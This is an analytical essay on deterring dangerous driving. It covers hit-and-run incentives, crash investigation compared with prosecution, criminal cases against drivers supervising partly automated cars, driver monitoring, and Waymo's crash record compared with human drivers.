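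British courts can't yet order a convicted driver to use an alcohol interlock. Police chiefs and campaigners complained about this in an open letter, which Fox reported in *Andy Burnham urged to back 'alcolocks' for repeat drink drivers*. The government consulted on the devices in 2026 but had not published its response by late November.

### When it pays to flee

A heavy sentence for killing someone gives drivers a reason to avoid a fatal crash, but also a reason to flee if one happens. Economists use the term *marginal deterrence* for setting penalties so that someone who has committed one offence still has a reason not to do something worse.

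Suppose a driver who stays at the scene expects a penalty S. A driver who flees has a chance q of being caught, and then expects a penalty H. Fleeing is the better gamble if

qH < S.

If staying means six years in prison and half of those who flee are caught, the penalty after fleeing has to exceed 12 years to make staying worthwhile. Raising the penalty for staying makes flight more attractive unless the penalty after fleeing or the chance of being caught also rises.

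For a drunk driver, H can even be lower than S, because the alcohol leaves the blood before the police can measure it. In England the offence of failing to stop carries at most six months in prison. Police who trace the driver can still bring a charge of causing death, but without a breath test they may struggle to prove that the driver was drunk. In Florida a driver who killed a cyclist in 2012 turned himself in 17 hours later, too late for a reliable alcohol test.

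*Hit-and-Run or Hit-and-Stay?* (French and Gumus, 2024) describes how several American states tried to remove the advantage of fleeing. Until 2013, leaving the scene of a fatal crash in Texas carried up to ten years in prison, half the maximum for killing someone while driving drunk. Legislators then made the two penalties equal. Equal penalties still favour flight unless the police catch everyone who flees. Italy's road homicide law goes further by doubling the maximum licence ban for drivers who leave the scene.

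Few people calculate like this in the minutes after a crash, and some panic. But Hopkins and Chivers (2019) interviewed British hit-and-run drivers and identified a group who left because they had been drinking and knew they could be prosecuted. Flight can turn an injury into a death, since 60% to 70% of road deaths happen within an hour of the crash and an ambulance may arrive later if the driver doesn't call one.

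### Hit-and-run deaths in the United States

French and Gumus tested whether stricter drink-driving laws led to more hit-and-run deaths. They used annual deaths in all 50 states from 1982 to 2008, during which every state lowered its alcohol limit to 0.08%, most from 0.10%. They adjusted for other traffic laws, fixed differences between states, national changes from year to year and a separate trend for each state.

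French and Gumus found that hit-and-run deaths rose by 8.3% after states adopted the lower blood alcohol limit, or about 122 a year across the country. They found no effect on other road deaths. The increase was clearest in cities and at weekends, which fits the idea that drunk drivers were fleeing. Daytime hit-and-run deaths also rose, which fits it less well. The result came mainly from the 32 states that changed their limit under federal pressure after 2000. National police crackdowns on drunk driving began in 2003 and may have caused some of the flight.

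The study could not measure flight directly because its records cover only fatal crashes and often contain no information about drivers who fled. French and Gumus suspect that drunk drivers fled to avoid the heavier penalties, but say they can't confirm it.

It is also unclear how many of the 122 people died because a driver fled. If drivers had fled only crashes that would have killed someone anyway, hit-and-run deaths would have risen and other road deaths would have fallen by the same number. That fall would have been about 0.3%, far too small for the study to detect. The number of additional deaths could therefore be anywhere from zero to 122 a year, or more given the statistical uncertainty. Even 122 is about 0.3% of American road deaths in those years.

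The study was also about a drink-driving limit, a conduct law. A longer sentence for killing someone raises S by much more, but only for drivers who have killed, and its effect on flight could be larger or smaller.

### China's 2003 traffic law

China's first major road safety law, passed in October 2003, took effect in May 2004. It introduced penalty points and compulsory insurance, banned driving after drinking, and made drivers liable by default when they hit a pedestrian or cyclist. A driver who fled became automatically responsible for the crash and lost their licence for life. Witnesses who reported a fleeing driver could receive a reward.

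Aney and Ho (2018), in *Deadlier Road Accidents?*, compared road crashes with accidental fires in 30 provinces between 2000 and 2007. Fires were a useful comparison because they had followed a similar trend before the law and should not have been affected by it. Relative to fires, road crashes fell by 47%, injuries by 18% and deaths by 8.8%, but deaths per crash rose by 57%.

One explanation that circulated in China was that drivers were deliberately killing the people they hit. Compensation for a death was a limited sum, whereas a badly injured survivor could cost the driver far more in care. Such a rule would be the opposite of marginal deterrence, because the driver would pay less for doing more harm. Aney and Ho found no evidence that such killings explained the rise:

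- If drivers were killing people they had injured, injuries per crash should have fallen, but they rose by 45%.
- Deaths per crash did not rise faster in provinces with expensive health care, where survivors would cost drivers most.
- Deaths per crash rose sharply in crashes involving motor vehicles, but showed no clear trend in those involving pedestrians or cyclists.

These tests can't rule out individual cases, and cameras appear to have recorded some. But the tests make it unlikely that the practice was common enough to affect the national figures.

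Aney and Ho's theoretical model predicts that more drivers would report crashes because the penalty for fleeing had risen, but they did not measure how many drivers fled. Their preferred explanation for the rise in deaths per crash is that safe drivers responded to the law more than dangerous ones. Suppose safe drivers cause 80 crashes with 8 deaths and dangerous drivers cause 20 crashes with 10 deaths. If safe drivers halve their crashes and dangerous drivers cut theirs by a tenth, crashes fall from 100 to 58 and deaths from 18 to 13, but deaths per 100 crashes rise from 18 to about 22.

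Reduced reporting may be a simpler explanation for much of the change. The law allowed drivers to settle crashes between themselves if nobody was hurt, so police probably stopped recording many minor crashes. That would raise injuries and deaths per recorded crash even if nobody drove differently. The fall in deaths is therefore better evidence of an improvement than the much larger fall in crashes.

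### Finding fault and preventing a repeat

After a fatal crash, detectives want to know whether someone committed a crime and whether they can prove it, while a safety investigator looks for what would prevent a similar crash. If a hedge at a junction hides approaching motorcycles, a court may rightly convict a driver who pulled out without looking properly, but the hedge will still block the view of other drivers.

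Aviation separates accident investigation from decisions about blame and liability. Under the international convention on civil aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents. Many countries also protect people who report their own mistakes. In the United States, a pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it to NASA's confidential system within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

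Fear of punishment seems to stop people from reporting a great deal of information. In 2001 Denmark passed a law protecting aviation staff who reported incidents. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 in the previous year to more than 900 in the first year of the new system, according to Nørbjerg (2003). More reports don't necessarily mean fewer accidents, but people need to hear about a problem before they can fix it. A driver in a fatal crash also has good reason to stay silent, and lawyers often advise it.

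British road deaths rarely receive this kind of investigation. RoadSafe's *Crash investigation stepped up a gear* (2018) says that the police concentrate on criminal responsibility. *Learning From Road Fatalities to Save Lives* (2024), by the campaign group PACTS, argues that this focus can lead them to overlook road design or an employer's policies. Coroners can publish a report on how to prevent future deaths, but they do so for only about 3% of road deaths. A prosecution can make such a report less likely, because in England and Wales a coroner must normally suspend an investigation when someone is charged with causing the death, and doesn't have to resume it after the trial.

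The law firm Watson Woodhouse (2010) compared two crashes that each killed one person. The Grayrigg train derailment of 2007 led to an 18-month inquiry and 29 safety recommendations. After a bus crash in Staffordshire in 2008, nobody investigated the cause, although local people had criticised the road and its sharp corners. The comparison shows how little attention a road death can receive. It does not show that a prosecution caused this lack of attention, and an inquiry might have found nothing wrong with the road.

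Britain has about four fatal crashes a day, too many to investigate each as thoroughly as a derailment. Finland has far fewer and sends teams of specialists to study every one. The teams take no position on guilt or compensation. The RAC Foundation's *Road collision investigation project final report* (2022), based on four years of work with three police forces, found a very strong case for a permanent British investigation branch. Transafe Network's *International Review of Road Collision Investigation Approaches* (2020) had recommended that such a branch be independent of the police.

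The government announced a branch in 2022, scaled the plan back in 2024 and revived it in January 2026. The new version would look for patterns in linked police and health data and would not attend every scene. Highways Magazine reported that the Department for Transport still had no launch date by the summer. The argument for the branch relies heavily on aviation and rail, where better technology and professional training also improved safety, so the branch's effect on road deaths is uncertain.

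### Facts and bereaved families

Defenders of prosecution can reply that it is often the reason anyone investigates a road death in detail. Police can seize a driver's phone, download data from the car and reconstruct its speed, and a trial tests their conclusions in public. RoadPeace, the British charity for road crash victims, argues in its leaflet *Collision Investigation Campaign* (2017) that poor investigations let guilty drivers escape, deprive victims of fair compensation and distort prevention efforts.

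Prosecution and safety investigation conflict more over what people say than over physical evidence. Courts and safety investigators can both use skid marks and phone records, but a driver who might go to prison is less likely to admit to having been tired or confused by the junction. Countries could reduce this conflict by keeping statements to safety investigators out of criminal trials, while letting police gather their own evidence. A trial is also an unreliable way to make facts public, since a guilty plea may end the case before witnesses give evidence.

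A prosecution can establish publicly, for bereaved families, that the death was a wrong and that a particular person was responsible. In England relatives can describe their loss to the court, and a conviction is evidence of fault if they later claim compensation. But long delays can prolong their distress, and the sentence can seem insulting. Many road deaths leave nobody to prosecute, and in those cases a safety inquiry could at least tell the families what happened.

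### If deterrence is weak

Even if prosecution deterred nobody, it would still be worthwhile to remove dangerous drivers from the road, establish the facts and recognise a family's loss. Of these, only recognising the loss really needs a criminal court. A licensing agency can take away a licence, an interlock can stop a drunk driver from starting the car, and an independent investigator can find out why a crash happened.

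None of these benefits gives much reason to lengthen sentences. Prison removes few of the people who would otherwise kill someone, and investigators learn nothing more when the maximum rises from 14 years to life. Longer sentences could tempt more drivers to flee, unless the police catch more of those who do. Some families would still want longer sentences because they think the driver deserves one, whether or not it saves anyone else.

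## Prosecuting the person behind the wheel of a partly automated car

When a car that is steering and braking for itself kills someone, there is often still a person in the driver's seat whom prosecutors can charge. American prosecutors have charged such a person at least four times since 2018. Like any other driver, this person can fear prison or dread killing somebody. But their job has changed from driving the car to watching it drive, which people do badly.

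### Why the human is still the driver

Ford's BlueCruise, Tesla's Autopilot and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are driver assistance systems that the engineering body SAE International classes as level 2. The system steers, accelerates and brakes, while the human has to watch the road, notice hazards and take over when the system fails. Like cruise control, switching it on doesn't change who is legally driving. Ford's manual warns owners that BlueCruise "does not relieve you of your responsibility to drive with due care", according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The board (NTSB) is a US agency that investigates crashes but cannot punish anyone.

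This rule makes sense because these systems miss some hazards, and if drivers could give up responsibility by pressing a button, nobody would have a duty to watch for those hazards. But the rule assumes that people can stay alert while the car does nearly all the driving.

### How well people supervise automation

In an experiment published in 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers do several flight-simulator tasks while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People seem to stop checking a machine once they trust it.

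Studies on real roads have had similar results. The NTSB cites several in which drivers looked away for longer, or used their phones and screens more, with driver assistance on. Reagan and colleagues found in 2021 that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with such a system as at the start. In a 2022 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 53% of General Motors' Super Cruise users and 42% of Autopilot users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving.

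Better automation can therefore make supervision worse. Suppose drivers need to intervene 100 times with an old system and miss 20 of those moments. If an improved system needs only 50 interventions over the same distance, but drivers miss 25 of them, crashes would rise by 25%. These numbers are invented, but one carmaker's later system did lead drivers to do more non-driving activities than its earlier version had.

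Short lapses in attention can also delay a driver's response. In one experiment the NTSB describes, people who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard, compared with 1.5 seconds after glances shorter than 1.1 seconds. At 75 mph, a car travels about 17 metres in that extra half-second.

### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing the car to drive itself, but Rafaela Vasquez, the employee in the driver's seat, had to watch the road and take over when needed, just as a driver using ordinary driver assistance must.

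The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her but never classified her as a pedestrian, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency and relied on the operator to brake. Vasquez was looking down towards the centre console until about a second before the impact. The car was doing 45 mph and was about 107 metres away when it detected Herzberg. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard would have needed about 60 metres to stop.

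Her phone account had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. Her lawyers said the show was only playing and that she was looking at Uber's messaging app for employees, according to Fox News. The NTSB concluded her personal phone had distracted her, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash.

The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. Uber had stopped putting a second employee in its test cars about five months before the crash. Managers rarely checked the footage of operators, yet had caught 18 of them breaking the phone policy in under a year. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had watched Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

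Prosecutors said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Endangerment is a conduct offence, so her conviction did not depend on anyone having died.

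### Gardena, 2019

On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla Model S left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, with Autopilot on. The car ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people inside. Prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

NHTSA, the federal regulator, investigated this crash and confirmed that Autopilot was on. The NTSB did not investigate it. A Tesla engineer testified that the car's sensors had registered a hand on the steering wheel. Those sensors could not detect whether Aziz Riad was looking at the road. Crash data showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. At the time, Autopilot did not stop for traffic lights, but Tesla let people use it on streets that had them.

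### Philadelphia, 2024

At 3:16 am on 3 March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E on BlueCruise hit two stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, killing their drivers. The Ford was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The NTSB estimated that its driver, Dimple Patel, had a blood alcohol level of 0.14% to 0.19%, and concluded that she had probably been using her phone.

Prosecutors charged the driver of a partially automated Mustang Mach-E with homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence and with involuntary manslaughter, according to ABC News' *Philadelphia woman who was driving a partially automated Mustang Mach-E charged*. Newsday reported that the case was still pending on 31 March 2026, with no trial date.

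Her lawyer has pointed out that Pennsylvania law requires a court to find that the intoxication caused the deaths, according to the Associated Press's *Philadelphia woman who was driving a partially automated Mustang Mach-E charged* (2024). The defence could point to a crash in San Antonio, Texas, eight days earlier. A driver who showed no signs of intoxication was using BlueCruise in the same model and hit a stationary car while distracted by the navigation screen. So a sober driver who trusted the system might have crashed in Philadelphia too. Prosecutors can reply that the NTSB listed alcohol as part of the probable cause and thought an attentive driver travelling at the speed limit would probably have had time to react.

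Speed also mattered because Ford's adaptive cruise control ignores stationary vehicles above 65 mph. The company feared that the system would otherwise brake for signs and bridges. This restriction is not clear from the manual. It would not have applied at 45 mph, although the sensors might still have missed the cars.

### Katy, 2026

On 19 June 2026 Michael Butler was delivering food in Katy, Texas, when his Tesla Model 3 went straight on at a junction where the road ended and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76. Butler told police that FSD was on. The data showed that he had engaged it but then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The NTSB put the speed at over 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Tesla and the arrest affidavit give 73 mph.

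Police arrested Butler on 1 July on a charge of manslaughter. A court set bail at $150,000 and barred him from driving, according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). As of mid-July, he had not yet stood trial, and the NTSB was still investigating the cause.

In Texas, manslaughter means causing a death recklessly, so the driver must have known about a serious risk and ignored it. According to the affidavit, Butler said he had changed the music on the touchscreen and eventually "passed out". He denied having felt ill, and tests found no alcohol or common street drugs. If he lost consciousness without warning, it would be hard to call him reckless. Tesla's head of AI said the accelerator was still down after the crash, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026). That could have happened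 because he blacked out, pressed the wrong pedal or sped deliberately.

Police also found searches on his phone such as "tesla fsd too timid", according to Engadget's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash that killed a woman*. The searches suggest that he was impatient with the system, but they do not explain why he pressed the pedal that evening.

The headline of *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) attributes the steering to a human, which goes further than the NTSB did. On Autopilot, pressing the accelerator overrides the speed control but leaves automatic steering and emergency braking on, according to Marquette University Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash*. Its author was unsure whether FSD works the same way. Pressing the accelerator explains the car's speed, but not why it didn't turn or brake.

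### How many prosecutions there have been

The Marquette post calls the Katy case, to its author's knowledge, the second prosecution of a driver for a crash caused by misusing an automated system. The earlier case it describes is evidently Gardena. The Tempe and Philadelphia cases bring the total to at least four.

| Driver | System | Original charge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafaela Vasquez | Uber prototype | Negligent homicide | Guilty plea to endangerment; three years' probation |
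| Kevin Aziz Riad | Tesla Autopilot | Vehicular manslaughter, two counts | No-contest plea; two years' probation |
| Dimple Patel | Ford BlueCruise | Homicide by vehicle while under the influence; involuntary manslaughter | Pending in March 2026 |
| Michael Butler | Tesla FSD, overridden | Manslaughter | Pending in July 2026 |

A count of two would be right if it excluded professional test operators and drunk drivers. The Katy case might not fit that narrow definition either, because Butler is accused of overriding the system. The real total could also be higher than four. The NTSB says that neither it nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on without Ford's help, so prosecutors elsewhere may have charged drivers without knowing that a system was steering.

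Many fatal crashes lead to no serious charge. In 2019, George McGee pressed the accelerator with Autopilot on, much as Butler is accused of doing, and killed a young woman in Florida. He received a $1,000 fine.

On 22 October 2026 a Tesla, reportedly with FSD on, killed a 71-year-old pedestrian on Interstate 80 in Vallejo, California (Barmann, 2026, *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*). The man was crossing the freeway in the early hours and the car was doing 70 mph, according to the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報's *Tesla「全自動駕駛」再惹禍* (2026). The 26-year-old driver said FSD was on, and police were looking for other drivers who may have hit the man and left. The first reports mentioned no charge. Even an attentive driver might have hit the man, because stopping from 70 mph takes nearly 120 metres, further than dipped headlights usually reveal a pedestrian.

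### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that human operators can take the blame for failures they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She compared them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples included the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447.

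Vasquez's case fits this idea best. Uber chose to rely on her for emergency braking, took away her colleague and hardly checked on her, yet only she faced a charge. Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that so many uneventful trips made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and criticises the NTSB for still naming her as the probable cause.

But losing concentration is different from streaming a television show, because nobody can choose to stay vigilant for hours, and Vasquez could have chosen not to stream. If she was looking at a work message, as her lawyers said, more of the blame belongs to Uber. She pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide whether she was watching the show or reading a message.

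The Gardena crash fits less well, because Aziz Riad had a working brake pedal and a freeway exit is an obvious place to take over. Still, Tesla let him use Autopilot where it couldn't obey traffic signals, and accepted a hand on the wheel as a sign of attention.

In Philadelphia, the case against Patel is largely about drunk driving, and she could face the same charge after a crash in an ordinary car. Ford shares some responsibility for the crash because it let drivers use BlueCruise far above the speed limit in a work zone, but that doesn't make Patel a scapegoat for its software.

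Elish's idea fits Butler's case badly, at least on the evidence so far. He blamed the system, but the car's data showed that he had taken control of the speed, which put the blame back on him. If he did pass out, he had no control at all, but the automation would not have been the reason.

Safety investigators can blame a driver and a manufacturer for the same crash. After a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine in 2018, the NTSB blamed both the inattentive driver and Tesla's design (Levin and Beene, 2019). But prosecutors have to prove that a particular defendant committed a crime, and that is usually easier against a driver with a phone than against a company where many people made the decisions. So drivers can end up as the only defendants even when prosecutors aren't trying to protect a company.

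### Whether prosecutions make other drivers watch the road

For people who use driver assistance, the chance of prosecution is very small. Prosecutors charged two Tesla owners between late 2021 and mid-2026. Condon reports that one NHTSA investigation of FSD covers 3.2 million Teslas. If an average of half that number were on the road during those years, prosecutors brought about one charge a year for every 4 million cars. That is about a hundredth of the rate at which Italian police report licence holders for road homicide. The comparison is rough, since many Tesla owners seldom use the system and Italian drivers use their cars for every kind of trip.

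Punishment has also been slow and fairly light. Vasquez was sentenced more than five years after her crash and Aziz Riad three and a half years after his, and neither went to prison. As in an ordinary car, a longer sentence is more likely to discourage deliberate risks, such as picking up a phone, than to stop a driver's mind from wandering. But drivers who trust the car to avoid crashes will think prosecution even less likely than other drivers do, and months of safe trips strengthen that trust. The prospect of regret also deters them less, because they don't expect to have anything to regret.

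There seems to be no study of whether people who use driver assistance became more attentive after any of these cases. Many cars already record how often drivers look away, so a carmaker could find out by comparing those records from before and after a well-publicised charge.

### Driver monitoring

A monitoring system's penalty is far milder than a court's but much more certain and immediate, because the system can respond to nearly every long look away within seconds. Older systems measure the force the driver applies to the steering wheel, while newer ones track the driver's eyes with a camera. When AAA tested four cars with distracted drivers for a 2022 report, the camera systems gave a warning about 50 seconds sooner on average.

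Ford's cars had cameras, and the drivers in San Antonio and Philadelphia still crashed. In his last five seconds, the San Antonio driver looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance was too short for him to recognise the stationary car but long enough to reset the timer. In Philadelphia, the NTSB's tests showed that a driver could hold a phone above the steering wheel and the camera would record a gaze at the windscreen. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, asks for more:

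| Driver's behaviour | Ford system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | No warning; a brief glance at the road resets the timer | Detection after 10 seconds in total within 30; only a 2-second look at the road resets it |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

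The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the 30 seconds before the crash, which should have triggered a warning under the European criteria. That warning might not have prevented the crash, since he had already received two in those 30 seconds, the later one eight seconds before impact.

Drivers can also learn to satisfy the monitor without paying more attention. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. After the first week, far fewer of the car's reminders escalated to stronger warnings, because the drivers responded faster. But they spent more of the time around each reminder looking away or doing something else. Monitoring changes drivers' behaviour, but there is still little direct evidence that it reduces crashes.

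### Tesla's recall and other software changes

In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over 2 million cars in the United States because Autopilot did too little to prevent misuse. A software update made the warnings more prominent, added checks, and temporarily suspended automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. Losing automatic steering is a penalty for people who like Autopilot, and they can expect to receive it if they keep ignoring the warnings.

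NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a part. It immediately opened another into whether the recall's software update had worked. Cars with the update had been in 20 further crashes, and drivers could decline or reverse part of it. Those 20 crashes can't show whether the update failed unless we also know how far people drove with Autopilot and how many crashes there would have been without the update. A good test would compare crashes per mile on Autopilot before and after the update, on the same kinds of road.

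Other changes would help even when the driver isn't looking. The NTSB recommended that Ford keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and set tighter limits on speeding. Even with Ford's speed-limiting feature on, a driver could have set the car to 65 mph in the Philadelphia work zone. At 45 mph, the driver could have seen the stopped cars for up to 7.9 seconds instead of about 5, if no other vehicle was in the way. The lower speed would also have cut the car's energy by about 60%, so even a driver who never looked up would have hit them much less hard.

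## When there is no driver to punish or to feel regret

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. An automated system does all the driving within set conditions, so prosecutors have no driver to charge after a fatal crash.

Some people object to driverless cars because there is no driver to punish or to feel regret. A driver who hits a pedestrian could go to prison, live with the memory for decades or get hurt in the crash. A machine faces none of this. The engineers who built it do have something to lose, but they are far from the road, and each can believe that someone else's work caused a death. If fear and regret restrain human drivers even slightly, driverless cars remove that restraint from every trip they take over.

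The objection combines a claim about safety, that more people will die if nobody in the car has anything to fear, with a claim about justice, that somebody should answer for a death even if punishing them saves no lives.

The threat of punishment gives drivers a reason to resist speeding, drinking and picking up the phone. Software doesn't get drunk or bored, so it has no such temptations and doesn't need the threat. But it can still be badly designed, and companies may be tempted to launch it too early, so the safety of autonomous vehicles should be judged by how often they crash.

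### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below come from the rates and differences Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
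|---|---|---|---|
| Someone killed or seriously injured | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Any airbag deployed | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |
| Anyone injured | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | −86% |

The figures for human drivers are based on police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways and counts only passenger vehicles. People never report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the reported number by 0.68 to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

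Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi's record also covers a single vehicle, so the fair comparison is with the rate of one crash per 100 miles.

Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the districts where its cars drive most. This probably makes a large difference in San Francisco, where its human benchmark is 6.7 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.5 in Los Angeles. The weighting is reasonable because busy streets are more dangerous, but it makes the 90% reduction in San Francisco depend heavily on the company's method.

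### An independent check

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. They read the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They then compared Waymo with human drivers across each whole urban area, without giving busy districts extra weight.

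Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its injury crash rate was 81% lower overall and about 76% lower in San Francisco, so the improvement there is large even without Waymo's weighting. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but that is based on only two crashes.

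Waymo's cars were also 91% less likely than human drivers to run into the back of another vehicle. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Only one involved a moving Waymo that hit someone and may have been partly to blame. That car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 mph to 6 mph.

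*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), covered the first 56.7 million rider-only miles. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Human drivers cause these crashes by missing a red light or misjudging a gap, mistakes that fear of prison does little to prevent.

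Some of the reduction in injuries comes from having fewer people in the cars, not from better driving. Nearly half of the Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. That can't explain the fall in airbag deployments, though, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

The results also don't cover freeways. In November 2026 California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo said the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets* (Weaver, 2026) reports that the company then suspended freeway rides everywhere.

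Other companies' cars may be safer or less safe than Waymo's. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that those companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Waymo's past record is also an imperfect guide to its future safety, because one faulty software update could make every car in the fleet more dangerous at once.

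### Whether the miles suffice for deaths

Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo had covered by June 2026.

Waymo's cars were in two fatal crashes in their first 127 million miles and were not directly responsible for either (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). Human drivers would have had about 2.8 fatal crashes over that distance. With so few crashes, Waymo's true fatal crash rate could be anywhere from 91% lower than the human rate to about 2.6 times as high. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News,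 2026, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*).

Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo had more deaths per mile than the average American driver, who covers about 80 million miles per death. But one fatal crash often involves several vehicles, so comparing Waymo's involvement in fatal crashes with deaths per mile makes Waymo look worse. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, human-driven vehicles were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, and Waymo vehicles once every 64 million. This favours Waymo, but its rate is based on only two crashes, too few for a reliable comparison.

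If driverless cars have 80% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, Waymo would need to drive about 400 million miles to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. If the true reduction is 50%, it would need about 1.2 billion. Both figures assume the human rate of 2.2, which may be too high for the slower streets where Waymo does much of its driving. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles. Waymo drove about 100 million in the first half of 2026.

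For now, the best evidence about deaths is indirect. Waymo has far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and those crashes have many of the same causes as fatal ones. Waymo also simulated real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A large reduction in deaths is therefore likely on city streets, although nobody can yet say how large.

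### How strong deterrence would have to be

Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year, and driverless cars would cause half as many over the same distance. The 1,000 figure already reflects any benefit of prosecution and regret, because these drivers know that they could go to prison and would feel terrible if they killed someone. Replacing them all with driverless cars would therefore save 500 lives a year, however strongly punishment deters people.

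A harder test for driverless cars is to assume that they halve the deaths that would occur *without* prosecution. If prosecution now prevents 10% of deaths, there would be 1,111 a year without it, and driverless cars would cause about 556. They would cause more than 1,000 only if prosecution now prevents more than half of the deaths that would otherwise happen.

Even Bruzzone and colleagues credited Italy's road homicide law with only an 11% fall in deaths. Abolishing prosecution could change the number of deaths by more than toughening it, but nothing in the evidence suggests that prosecution prevents anywhere near half of all road deaths.

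Driverless cars could also affect the people who still drive. If fewer trials made human drivers less afraid of prison, they might take more risks. Let s be the share of driving that becomes driverless and r the reduction in deaths on those miles. Total deaths would rise only if the remaining drivers' death rate rose by more than

s × r / (1 − s).

| Share of driving that is driverless | Deaths per driverless mile 20% lower | 50% lower | 80% lower |
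|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 8.9% |
| 25% | 6.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

While driverless cars are rare, slightly worse driving by everyone else could cancel their benefit. But it isn't clear why people would drive worse, since prosecutors could still charge them as they do now.

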